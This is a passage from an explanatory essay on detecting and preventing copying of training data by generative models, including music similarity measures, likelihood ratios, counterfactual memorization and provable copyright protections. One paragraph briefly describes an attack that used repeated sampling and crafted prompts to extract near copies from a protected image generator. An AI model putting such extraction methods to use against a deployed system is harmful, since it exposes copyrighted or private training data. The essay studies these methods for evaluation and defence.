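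They first compared the measure with listeners' judgments. Listeners heard a target clip and two others, drawn from four levels of similarity, and chose which of the two was more like the target. They chose a clip from the top level over a random one about 98 percent of the time with either network. When the two clips came from the two middle levels, listeners agreed with the measure 73 percent of the time for CLAP and 72 percent for CLMR. The measure also usually found the original after a change of up to three semitones in pitch or about 10 percent in speed.

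The researchers then generated 10,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts. Of these outputs, 32 percent had a CLMR similarity of 0.875 or more to at least one training clip, where 0.875 is the center of the top level in the listening test. Only 0.9 percent reached 0.955. Barnett and colleagues conclude that small sets of training songs were highly influential at least 30 percent of the time.

That conclusion goes too far, because the listening test showed only that the measure ranks likeness much as people do, and likeness can have causes other than influence. Their own figures also suggest that a score of 0.875 is not unusual. They placed this level two standard deviations above the mean similarity between a training clip and its 10,000 nearest neighbors. If the scores follow the bell curve they fitted, an average training clip has more than 200 neighbors at least that close, and copying can hardly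 explain most of them. The study needed to run the same search with human recordings from outside the training data to show how often uncopied music reaches the cutoff.

### Planting known amounts of copying

In *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues created 120,000 test excerpts with a known source and a known amount of copying. They took 30-second excerpts in six genres, from heavy metal to bolero, and inserted a piece of one song at a random point in another song of the same genre. The pieces lasted 1.5, 3, 4.5, 7.5 or 15 seconds, which is 5 to 50 percent of the excerpt.

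The researchers tested five measures. Two compared embeddings, one of them from CLAP, and both could distinguish songs with as little as 5 percent copying from the baseline of different songs in the same genre. A third, designed to recognize cover versions, could detect 5 percent copying in three genres and 10 percent in the others. A fourth, which compares the labels an audio classifier assigns, detected copying but could not distinguish small amounts from large ones. The last, Fréchet audio distance, scored the songs with planted copies as less similar to their sources than unrelated songs were, so the researchers dropped it. The other four make up their tool, MiRA (Music Replication Assessment), which they say can detect copying above about 10 percent.

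That figure comes from testing whether thousands of pairs with copying differed on average from thousands without. With so many pairs, even a small average difference is statistically significant. The researchers do not report how often MiRA would detect three copied seconds in a single song, or how often it would flag a song with no copying. The planted pieces were also exact recordings, which the audio-matching software behind song-recognition apps could find. A generator usually produces a new rendition of the music instead.

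A later study, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this last difference is serious. The researchers searched a music generator's training data for matches to individual instrumental parts in its output. Several detectors each flagged the closest matches, and the researchers themselves listened to these and confirmed 32 as reproductions. CLAP, which had done so well on planted recordings, found only one. Two detectors that recognize different versions of the same piece found 22 and 29, though fewer than half of the parts they flagged were reproductions. The best detector was the researchers' own. All but one of the 32 matched a duplicate of the recording in the prompt, so they may not be typical of copying from memory. Still, almost all the parts CLAP flagged sounded similar to their matches but shared no melody or chords with them.

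No measure seems to cover everything listeners mean by a match. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 83 experts which of two excerpts better matched a third in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. The cover-version measure tracked their judgments of melody and harmony, while the embeddings did better on rhythm, voice and timbre. The experts agreed with each other most about melody.

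### Following a melody through a new arrangement

*MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) is designed to recognize a melody when nearly everything around it has changed. The researchers started with 1,568 songs in a digital format that lists the notes for each instrument. A program identified the melody in each song and made three altered versions by replacing instruments, removing some of the accompaniment, breaking chords into successive notes and splitting long notes in two. It also shifted the pitch of the recordings up or down by as much as four semitones and changed their speed by up to 10 percent.

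The researchers trained a network on ten-second segments in groups of three: one from a song, one from the same place in another version of it, and one from a different song. The training pulled the embeddings of the first two together and pushed the third's away. To compare two songs, the program scores every segment of one against every segment of the other. It counts two segments as a match if they score above 0.5, and two songs as a match if more than 20 percent of the segments in each have a match in the other.

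MelodySim correctly classified about 97 percent of the pairs in a test on songs kept out of training. It caught almost all of the 546 matching pairs and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of 546 unrelated pairs. One in seven matching pairs compared a song with itself, which made the matches slightly easier to catch. The false matches matter more in practice, because a search of 100,000 unrelated training songs would produce about 6,000 of them, though a 6 percent rate is tolerable for comparing two songs in a lawsuit.

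It is also unclear how much MelodySim relies on melody. Twelve listeners rated the melodies of matching pairs 4.5 out of 7 for similarity, against 1.9 for unrelated pairs. But they also rated the rest of the music as more similar in matching pairs, 3.9 against 2.3, so the network could have used those similarities too. Lu and colleagues suspect that it also responds to texture, because the matches in a pair often cover most of both songs instead of recurring where the melody does. They had not yet tested it on real plagiarism cases.

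*SSIMuse* (2025) compares musical scores as images, with the notes as marks on a grid. In controlled tests, it detected copies of at least one bar, including copies played faster or slower.

### Fixing the test before seeing the outputs

Like a musicologist comparing two songs, a researcher should choose the unit of comparison, the measure and the cutoff in advance. The unit should be the smallest piece whose copying would matter, which might be a line of lyrics, a two-bar phrase of a melody, or a function in computer code. If the unit is too large, averaging can hide a short copied passage, and if it is too small, every output will match something in the training data. For a mathematical proof, the unit is a step in the argument, and none of the measures above can reliably detect a copied step once someone has rewritten the text.

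The similarity measure should ignore changes that still leave a copy, such as moving a melody to another key. The cutoff should be based on material that the model cannot have copied, or that cannot have been copied from the training data. This material should resemble the outputs in genre and length, because two techno tracks will resemble each other more than a techno track resembles a bolero. The MiRA paper recommends a control group of this kind.

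The control group needs checking too. Kim and colleagues set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 25 of 497 outputs made from supposedly unseen recordings. For their own detector, 9 of those 25 turned out to match the training data, because the same recordings had been registered twice and one copy was used in training. Such duplicates in the control group make the cutoff too strict, so the detector misses copies.

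Researchers can estimate how often the measure misses a copy by planting known copies and counting how many it fails to flag. Suppose a researcher is testing a generator of folk tunes and sets the cutoff so that 50 of 1,000 unseen tunes exceed it, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The researcher then plants 200 copies of training tunes. The measure catches 97 of the 100 that differ from the original only in key, and 60 of the 100 in which several notes have also changed. After these tests, the researcher runs the measure on 1,000 outputs, and it flags 80.

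If none were copies, about 50 flags would be expected. Let c be the number of copies, and suppose they are of the harder kind:

0.60 × c + 0.05 × (1,000 − c) = 80

This gives a c of about 55. If the copies are of the easier kind, 0.97 replaces 0.60 and c is about 33. Either way, only about 32 of the 80 flagged tunes are copies, so a flag is a reason to examine a tune more closely and does not prove that the model copied it. The estimate also depends on the planted copies resembling the real ones. If the generator disguises its sources in a way the researcher didn't imitate, the true number could be much higher.

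## Discounting what is common

A generated tune may match a training tune only because both contain a phrase found in thousands of other tunes. The value of a match as evidence depends on its chance match rate, which is how often unrelated works match that closely. For short melodies, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of this rate.

### How many melodies there are

Eight pitches, such as the white keys from one C to the next, can form 64 two-note melodies (8 × 8) and about 68.7 billion twelve-note melodies (8¹²). In 2019 Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin used a computer to generate all the twelve-note melodies, which fit on an ordinary hard drive.

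If ten million passages are written by people who never heard a particular line, and all eight pitches are equally likely at every note, the number of passages expected to contain that line by chance is ten million divided by the number of possible lines. The last column of the table uses five choices per note instead of eight, for reasons explained below.

| Length of line | Possible lines | Expected matches, eight equal choices | Expected matches, about five choices |
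|---|---|---|---|
| 7 notes | 2.1 million | 5 | 128 |
| 9 notes | 134 million | 0.07 | 5 |
| 12 notes | 68.7 billion | 0.00015 | 0.04 |

Even if every note were equally likely, a shared seven-note line would be almost no evidence of copying if someone found it by searching ten million passages. A shared twelve-note line would be very strong evidence under the same assumption, but real melodies match far more often than it predicts because composers favor some patterns. Sapp, Liu and Selfridge-Field (2004), in *Search-Effectiveness Measures for Symbolic Music Queries in Very Large Databases*, counted the tunes that begin like one opening on scale positions 1-3-5-5. The counts seem to come from the 8,473 folk songs in their collection.

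| Opening notes compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes that begin the same way | 2,493 | 566 | 288 | 126 | 64 | 18 |
| Predicted number | 1,643 | 304 | 64 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

The prediction already allows for some notes being more common than others. It fails because it treats each note as independent of the one before, but composers who have written 1-3-5 have strong habits about what comes next. Some of the excess is probably not chance, though, since folk songs descend from one another and a few of those 126 openings may be copies.

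The figure of five choices per note is a rough estimate from the full collection of about 100,000 openings and themes. On average, fewer than six notes were enough to narrow the collection to ten matches, so each note must have cut the number of matches by a factor of about five. This factor is an average, and a run down the scale will match far more entries than an awkward series of leaps.

Sapp and colleagues found that whether a melody rises or falls at a given note is almost unrelated to whether the next note is longer or shorter. In the folk songs, they needed 7.4 notes to narrow the search to ten matches using only rise and fall, but 4.6 notes when they added this crude information about rhythm. A phrase that matches in both pitch and rhythm is therefore much better evidence than one that matches in pitch alone, but percent melodic identity ignores rhythm.

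### The likelihood ratio

The chance match rate is half of what a judge of copying needs. The other half is how probable the likeness would be if there had been copying, and the likelihood ratio combines them:

likelihood ratio = probability of the likeness if copied ÷ probability of the likeness if not copied

A ratio of 1 means the likeness is not evidence for or against copying. The odds of copying after comparing the works equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

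Suppose a music generator's output shares a phrase with an older song, and only 1 in 100,000 unrelated songs contains that phrase. A generator that copied the song might have altered the phrase, so say there was a 50 percent chance it would survive. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00001, or 50,000. If there was already some reason to suspect this song, and this put the odds of copying at 1 to 1,000, the shared phrase raises them to 50 to 1 in favor.

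But suppose nobody suspected the song, and a program found it by comparing the output with 200,000 songs. About two unrelated songs among them would contain the phrase by chance. If there was a 50 percent chance that the output copied one of the 200,000, the expected number of matches due to copying is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The probability that any one match is due to copying is then 0.25 ÷ 2.25, about 11 percent. The likelihood ratio for the matching song is still 50,000, but before the search that song had only a 1 in 400,000 chance of being the source.

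Searching many outputs makes this worse. A researcher who checks 1,000 outputs against 200,000 songs makes 200 million comparisons and should expect about 2,000 chance matches of this kind. The usual correction divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false match below 1 in 100, the researcher must ignore any phrase with a chance match rate above 1 in 20 billion. An average twelve-note line, with five choices per note, is far too common to meet that threshold.

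Copyright lawsuits over songs often begin when someone notices a match after hearing many songs, and nobody counts the ones that didn't match. Selle noticed one song out of all those he had ever heard, and many other songwriters were listening to the radio too. Some of them were bound to hear a tune that matched their own by coincidence.

Multiplying the rates for several shared features shows how often they occur together only if the features are independent. Pitch and rhythm are nearly independent, but an even beat and a particular synthesizer sound probably aren't, because both may come with the genre.

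The "striking" similarity at issue in Selle's case is a rough legal counterpart to a very large likelihood ratio. Laroche (2019) points out in *Striking Similarities* that judges may disagree about whether a similarity is "substantial" or "striking", since nobody has attached a number to either term.

### Weighting melodic figures by rarity

Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) used their database of 14,063 pop songs to measure how common each short melodic figure is. Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) summarize the approach as breaking melodies into features, weighting these by how common they are in pop history, and then comparing the melodies. The weight is:

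weight of a figure = log (songs in the collection ÷ songs that contain the figure)

A figure that occurs in every song has a weight of 0. In "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", a repeated note followed by a leap up a fifth has a weight of 1.57, and the same leap followed by a repeated note has a weight of 1.36. A repeated note followed by a step down, which occurs three times in the tune, has a weight of only 0.16. The weights of the tune's nine different three-note figures add up to 5.26.

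One version of the program divides the weight of the shared figures by the weight of all the figures in the plaintiff's song. A later song that shared only the two figures with the leap would score 2.93 ÷ 5.26, or 56 percent. One that shared only the four most common figures would score 15 percent. Without the weights, the scores would be 22 and 44 percent, and the song that shared only common figures would seem more likely to be a copy.

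This improves on counting notes. But the figures are at most five notes long and have no rhythm, so an unusual arrangement of ordinary figures counts for little. A hit's figures also become common when hundreds of songwriters imitate it, so the collection should contain only songs older than the later of the two in dispute, and preferably older than both.

### Using a model's own training

A generative model has trained on an enormous number of works, so it might replace a separate count of how common an element is. In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) propose using a model's tendency to produce whatever was most common in its training data, which they call data-driven bias. When they covered the apple in Magritte's *The Son of Man*, the image generator Stable Diffusion filled the gap with men's faces. GPT-2 gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74 as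 the next word after "put words in someone's".

After "play it by", however, GPT-2 preferred "yourself" to "ear". "Play it by ear" is just as much a stock phrase, so a cliché would look original by this measure.

Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024), in *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, measure how familiar a picture is to an image generator. They leave the generator unchanged and search for invented tokens that make it reproduce the picture. Their measure of originality is the smallest number of tokens needed, from one to five. They also check that the generator can still vary the picture, for example by adding a cat, in case the tokens only force it to produce a fixed image.

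They tested this on generators trained only on pictures of colored shapes, where they controlled how often each combination occurred. Most pictures of common combinations needed one token, rare ones two or three, and combinations missing from the training data four or five. Counting tokens for a missing combination requires a generator that can draw it, which depends on how varied the training data is. A generator trained only on blue squares and red circles drew a blue square and a red circle when prompted with "blue circle". A generator trained on as many as 60 combinations of shape, color, size and texture could reliably draw one that the researchers had left out.

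Results on real pictures were less tidy. Lower numbers mean a closer reproduction:

| Picture | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common house | 0.31 | – | – | – | – |
| Original house | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Original sports photograph | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The original house needed five tokens to get about as close as the common one did with one, as Haviv and colleagues predicted. But the sports photograph came out best with two tokens, and adding more made it worse.

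A more basic problem is that a model can be familiar with a feature because it has seen many copies of one work. Van Gogh's "Starry Night" needs only one token because the training data contain so many reproductions of it, not because many painters arrived at the same swirling sky. Hacohen and colleagues recommend removing duplicates and making the training data representative of the culture. That would deal with identical files, but parodies and photographs of posters would remain. Estimating a chance match rate requires counting the people who produced a feature independently, and a model's familiarity with the feature doesn't reveal that number.

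### How much shorter the description becomes

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, compare a new work with one particular earlier work. Their measure is how much the earlier work helps someone who has to describe the new one:

derivation similarity = shortest description of the new work without the earlier work − shortest description with it

A description here is a computer program that outputs the new work. Its complexity is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Both programs may use background material, which includes facts, public domain works and anything else copyright does not protect, and this material does not count toward their complexity.

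A twelve-note line on eight pitches takes 36 bits to spell out, at three bits per note. If an earlier song of 256 notes contains the line, a program can give its starting position in 8 bits and its length in 4, which saves 24 bits. But if the line is also in a background list of 1,000 stock phrases, 10 bits are enough to pick it out, and having the earlier song saves nothing. (These counts ignore the few bits of code that both programs need.) Running time also counts against a program, since otherwise a very short one could try all 68.7 billion possible lines until it hit the right one.

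Scheffler and colleagues avoid probabilities, but their approach is closely related to the likelihood ratio. In an efficient code, something half as probable takes one more bit to describe. A saving of 24 bits therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2²⁴, or 17 million, provided the background reflects how other people write.

The measure is better than any count of past works when the task dictates the result. In a 1971 case, two jewelers had made similar bee-shaped pins covered in gems. The arrangement of the gems followed from the shape of the bee and the size of the stones, so a short program could work it out without the earlier pin. Few people make jeweled bees, so the arrangement might be rare, but it would still be poor evidence of copying. The same applies to two proofs of a theorem with only one natural approach.

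Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so Scheffler and colleagues suggest that each side in a lawsuit submit the shortest program it can find. They report that the measure agrees with the courts in every case they tested. This is weak support, because they knew the outcomes and in several cases assumed that the two programs would be about the same length. The result also depends heavily on what is included in the background. A defendant could try to add two random-looking strings that combine to produce the disputed work, and someone would have to notice them.

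The background also has to suit the question. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher copied listings from a telephone company's directory, including four fictitious ones that the company had planted to catch copyists. Scheffler and colleagues treat the fictitious listings as unprotected facts and supply them to both programs as part of the background, so the measure comes out near zero. That is sensible for judging infringement, but the planted listings are the best evidence that copying took place, so detecting copying requires leaving them out of the background. Spelling out four made-up seven-digit numbers takes about 93 bits, while pointing to four entries among the directory's 7,700 takes about 52. The numbers alone would then save about 41 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two trillion.

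### Two hard cases

Suppose a songwriter copies a plain run down the scale from a friend's demo, and a video of the session shows the copying. Suppose also that two other songwriters, who have never heard each other's work, both write the same peculiar twelve-note line.

| Measure | Common phrase, copied from one source | Rare phrase, reached independently |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency weights | Low similarity, because many songs contain the figures | High similarity, because few songs contain them |
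| Tokens a model needs (applied to music) | Few, so the phrase looks generic | Many, so the phrase looks original |
| Description length | Little or no saving | Large saving, unless the task dictates the phrase |

The results suggest the wrong answer in both cases, although the token count doesn't compare two works and can only suggest how surprising a match would be. A low score for the run down the scale is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for evidence against copying. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the likeness barely changes the odds of copying, and the video settles the question. Without a video, a shared mistake elsewhere in the two songs might settle it.

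Refining the measures would not resolve the other case, in which two songwriters independently reach the same rare phrase, because the songs would look the same if one songwriter had copied the other. Only evidence from outside the music can help, such as dated drafts or proof that neither songwriter could have heard the other's song. Such evidence is harder to find when a model reaches a rare phrase independently, since there are usually no drafts and the training data may well contain the earlier song.

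### Human works written after the collection closed

For most kinds of output, nobody can calculate the chance match rate from first principles. Researchers can instead estimate it by applying the same measure to works that people made after the reference collection closed. The collection cannot contain those works, so they will not match themselves.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary requests. They calculated what share of each answer consisted of runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text gathered up to March 2022, discounting anything the chatbot could have copied from the prompt. The average share ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

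These figures alone could reflect only stock phrases. For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected human short stories, explanations and film reviews, all posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three groups, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5 percent. Most people evidently don't need stock phrases of 50 characters to write a story or explain a fact.

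The film reviews show how a control can go wrong. Their median overlap was zero, but their average was over 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarized. A researcher who used the average would have concluded that people reproduce existing text about as much as some of the models do. Researchers should therefore read the highest-scoring human works before using them as a control. They would now also have to check that people wrote them, since so much text posted online comes from chatbots.

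Even a clean control measures how much overlap ordinary writing produces, which is more than pure coincidence, because the writers had read the web too and may have borrowed from it unconsciously. Aerni and colleagues also made a comparison that kept the writer the same. They asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models must have taken some of that text from what they had learned about those events, though even the articles on later events could reuse phrases from older news.

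The size of the control group limits how low a rate researchers can establish. If none of 1,000 human stories reaches a given score, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Such a control can therefore safely support a likelihood ratio of at most about 330. To establish the rate of 1 in 100,000 in the song example, a researcher would need about 300,000 unconnected songs with no matches.

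## Testing whether the model would have produced it anyway

A developer can retrain a model without the disputed source and check whether it still produces the same output. This counterfactual test gives a chance match rate for the model itself, rather than one borrowed from human writers. Courts cannot run this test on a songwriter, who cannot unhear a song, so they have to judge from other people's music how likely a match was without copying. Retraining is expensive, and the result depends heavily on exactly what the developer leaves out.

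### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score:

counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Suppose eight small music models predict the last ten notes of an unusual twelve-note line. The four trained on the line get 9, 10, 8 and 9 notes right, an average accuracy of 0.9. The four trained without it get 3, 4, 2 and 3, an average of 0.3. The line's score is the difference, 0.6. On a plain run down the scale, both groups might average 0.95, so its score would be zero. Subtracting the averages discounts common material, so nobody has to list it.

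The test needs several models trained with the document and several trained without it, because chance in training can make two models differ noticeably even when their data are the same. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in a collection.

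In the news collection, an announcement typed in capital letters scored 0.65 and an ordinary report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Template-generated web pages about stock options scored about 0.04. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had only 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 passes over their data, which is unusual.

A low score does not rule out copying. If a hundred copies of a song are in the training data, removing one makes almost no difference, so the song scores near zero even if the model can reproduce it verbatim. Zhang and colleagues found that, among 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Anyone testing for copying should therefore remove the covers, transcriptions and lyric pages along with the original recording.

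Zhang and colleagues also measured influence, which is the same subtraction with accuracy measured on a text other than the training document x, such as a disputed output. The most influential documents were nearly identical to the texts they influenced. The influence was 0.12 for a news agency story that appeared on two websites, and 0.04 for two separate reports of a turkey recall.

High influence does not prove copying either. Suppose only one training tune follows a figure with its mirror image. A model might learn the device from that tune and apply it to a completely different figure. The model would never produce the result without the tune, yet it has copied no notes. The counterfactual test shows that the output depended on the source, but we still have to compare the two works to see what the model took.

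### Two models with no training image in common

Removing one example at a time requires many models. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) needed only two for a comparison because they replaced the whole training set at once. They trained pairs of diffusion models on photographs of celebrities' faces, after filtering out duplicates. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The two models in each pair were trained on sets of equal size with no photographs in common, and then generated images from the same starting noise.

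| Photographs per model | What the two models generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of photographs from their own training sets |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training photograph, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same image as each other, unlike the photographs in either set |

If the two models generate the same face after training on different sets of photographs, the face cannot depend on a photograph that was in only one set. This is better evidence against copying than a failed search for a match, because a search may miss an altered copy. But the face could still depend on something the two sets had in common. The same celebrities were probably in both, so a much-photographed face could have had an outsized effect.

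Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as almost no variation between models trained on different data. They point out that this leaves open whether what the models agree on is correct. Two networks of the same design have the same built-in tendencies, so they can make the same mistake. In another experiment, a network trained on 100,000 pictures of plain disks should have learned that the pictures varied in only five ways, such as the disk's size and position. It also retained unnecessary rippling patterns, which made it worse at removing faint noise.

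In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) studied what agreement between models proves. They analyzed linear models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Their artificial data vary equally in every direction except one, along which they vary more. That direction represents the data's main hidden factor, such as the lighting in a set of portraits.

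The models' outputs come to agree gradually, once the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions (for images, roughly the number of pixels). The hidden factor appears suddenly, at a point that depends on its strength:

examples needed = dimensions ÷ strength²

The strength is the extra variance in the special direction, compared with a variance of 1 in every other direction. With 1,000 dimensions and a strength of 0.5, the models need 4,000 examples to begin to find the factor. With slightly fewer, they have learned essentially nothing about it, but their outputs already have a cosine similarity of more than 0.9, according to Maillard and Goldt's formula. Missing one direction in a thousand barely changes the similarity of whole outputs. For a factor of strength 2, the models would need only 250 examples, and they would find it before their outputs agreed closely.

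So convergence does not prove that two models have learned the true distribution, meaning the range of possible images and how likely each one is. They may have learned most of the variation but missed the factor that organizes it. Maillard and Goldt also mention a simpler failure, where both models learn the same few kinds of image and miss the rest. For example, two face generators could agree perfectly even if neither ever draws anyone in a hat.

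Real photographs were harder to analyze, because a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation and models learn those easily. After adjusting for this, Maillard and Goldt found a sudden transition in their own diffusion models and in the images from Kadkhodaie's models. Their adjusted measure rises as the training sets grow, so the largest of those models may well have learned the main factor too. Whether text models behave the same way is an open question.

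*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* proves a related result. If real images lie on a thin curved surface within the space of all possible images, a diffusion model can learn the shape of that surface long before it learns how common each image on it is. Such a model produces new and plausible images, but in the wrong proportions. This error matters more to a scientist using the model to estimate how often something occurs than to someone investigating a copied picture.

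### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

A developer can also use a comparison model to prevent copying in advance. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model near access-free if its outputs are never much more likely than they would be from a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. For every protected work, prompt and output y:

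log₂ (probability of y from the model ÷ probability of y from the safe model) ≤ k

The model's chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's. If the safe model would do so once in a billion attempts and k is 10, the model's chance is at most about one in a million. The ratio in the formula resembles the likelihood ratio for copying, so a small k also limits how much evidence any one output could provide that the model drew on the work.

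Training a safe model for every work would cost far too much, but Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the training data in half so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each. Whatever the work, one of the two never saw it. For each possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up so that they add to 100 percent. Suppose Song A is in the first half and Song B in the second:

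| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Song B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New tune 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| New tune 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each model trained on half the data reproduces a song half the time, but the combined model never does. The new tunes are twice as likely in the combined model as in either of the two, so k is log₂ 2, or 1. The method keeps what two separately trained models have in common, much like the faces in Kadkhodaie's experiment. It fails if a cover of Song A ends up in the second half of the data, because both models may then give the song a high probability.

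A safe model can also be one trained only on material that predates the work. An investigator could use an older version of the disputed model for this, without retraining. If the older version produces the disputed phrase about as often as the newer model, the newer model probably would have produced it without training on the work. If the older version never produces the phrase, that is weaker evidence that the newer model relied on the work, because it may simply be better at writing music.

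Cohen quotes a legal objection from another paper by Cooper and Grimmelmann, written with Lee. The objection is that you can't defend copying a work from the plaintiff by saying you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. This is right as law, and it also applies to the evidence. A safe model that learned the song from an overlooked cover would produce it "anyway", but that isn't evidence of independent creation.

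### Many prompts, and a clean room

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can still copy word for word. One proof uses the two-model method. Suppose a prompt describes a song's theme and genre, which copyright doesn't protect. The first model has memorized the song and always returns it for this prompt. The second model was not trained on the song and gives it a probability of 1 in 100 million. Because the first model gives every other output a probability of zero, the method leaves only the song, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 makes it certain. The formula still holds, but k for this prompt is about 27, which is too large to give any protection.

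Another proof covers models for which k is small on every prompt. It considers a model that answers each prompt with heads or tails, and a safe model that does so at random. If k is 0.1, the first model may answer heads up to about 53.6 percent of the time. Each prompt could therefore correspond to one binary digit of the training data, with the model slightly favoring heads if the digit is one and tails if it is zero. About a thousand answers to the same prompt would reveal its digit with 99 percent confidence, and a user could recover the entire dataset by repeating this for each digit.

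Cohen built these models to break the definition, so the proofs do not show that ordinary models would behave like this. Cohen does recount some practical evidence, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a version of this protection. A picture's original caption produced a close copy 0.4 percent of the time. When the attackers generated many images and kept the closest, that rose to 13.6 percent, and with specially written prompts it reached 77 percent. The version they tested differed somewhat from the original, so the attack is strong but not conclusive evidence against the original.

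Cohen's alternative comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. Cohen imagines the same user working with a model trained on data with the work and everything derived from it removed. The user counts as blameless if the chance of copying in that clean room is at most a small number, β. Training is clean if every blameless user also has at most a small chance, κ, of copying with the real model. This covers everything the user does, including asking a thousand times.

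Cohen shows that differential privacy can provide such a guarantee. This is a way of training, usually with added noise, that limits how much any single item can change the result. Ignoring a small extra term, the presence of one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. The data must also be "golden", with at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. If the data draw on N copyrighted works, then:

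κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

If a user would copy once in a million attempts in the clean room, the real risk with 10,000 works and an ε of 1 is at most 2.7 percent. With 200,000 works and an ε of 5, the upper bound for the same user is about 30, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

The clean-room definition is better than near access-freeness because it covers a whole series of prompts, but it is harder to apply. Cohen considers golden data hopeless for pretraining and feasible only for later training on perhaps tens of thousands of items. Nobody, including the user, can check β. Cohen is confident that a careful person can keep β tiny because people avoid copying every day, but George Harrison failed to avoid it despite being an experienced songwriter.

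### Estimates from a model's gradients

Most investigators cannot retrain a large model even once, so researchers have tried to estimate the effect of removing an example. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The functions estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the model's output.

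The simplest possible model has one parameter, the average of its training data. For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average is 6, and removing the 10 lowers it to 5. The influence function estimates this change by dividing the distance between the removed number and the average by the number of items, giving 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The true change is 1. The estimate is too small because it assumes that the effect of slightly reducing the number's weight stays constant until the number is completely removed.

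The error shrinks as the dataset grows, but neural networks introduce other problems. The full calculation needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter, to record how changes in one affect the best value of another. For Kadkhodaie's face generator, a small network with 7.6 million parameters, the table would have about 58 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A network may also end up with quite different parameters when it is trained again. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found that influence functions require heavy computation and are fragile.

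Some simpler methods compare gradients. An example's gradient shows how each parameter should change to improve the model's prediction of that example. A training song gets a high score if the changes that help the model predict it would also help the model predict the disputed output. GradDot takes the dot product of the two gradients, GradCos does the same but ignores their size, and TracIn sums the dot products from several points in training. TRAK compresses the gradients and combines results from several models.

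Researchers usually validate these methods by training new models on random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its items and check how well the totals predict the new models' behavior on the output. In a benchmark using a model that generates piano music as notes, the correlation was 0.32 for TRAK and 0.09 for GradDot, where 1 would be perfect. Even TRAK's scores are therefore weak evidence that a particular song influenced a particular output.

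### Making the model forget

Other methods approximate the retrained model. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes combining the outputs of several models trained on different subsets of the data. To remove an example, a researcher drops the models trained on it. This takes almost no time once the models exist, but it has to be planned before training, so it doesn't help with a model that has already been released.

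For an existing model, researchers use unlearning, which is further training intended to remove the effect of particular material. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) unlearns the disputed image, then ranks the training images by how much worse the model has become at reproducing them. To validate the method, the researchers trained new models from scratch without the highest-ranked images and tested whether these models could still represent the disputed one. This is a direct check, but it removes the images as a group, so it does not show how much each one mattered.

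*GUDA* (Murata, Takida et al., 2026) removes whole groups of images, such as all those in one artist's style. Adding up scores for single images would not correctly measure the group's influence. For example, a model trained on two recordings of a song might still reproduce the song if either one were removed, so each recording's influence would be near zero, and so would their sum. But the model could not reproduce the song if both were removed.

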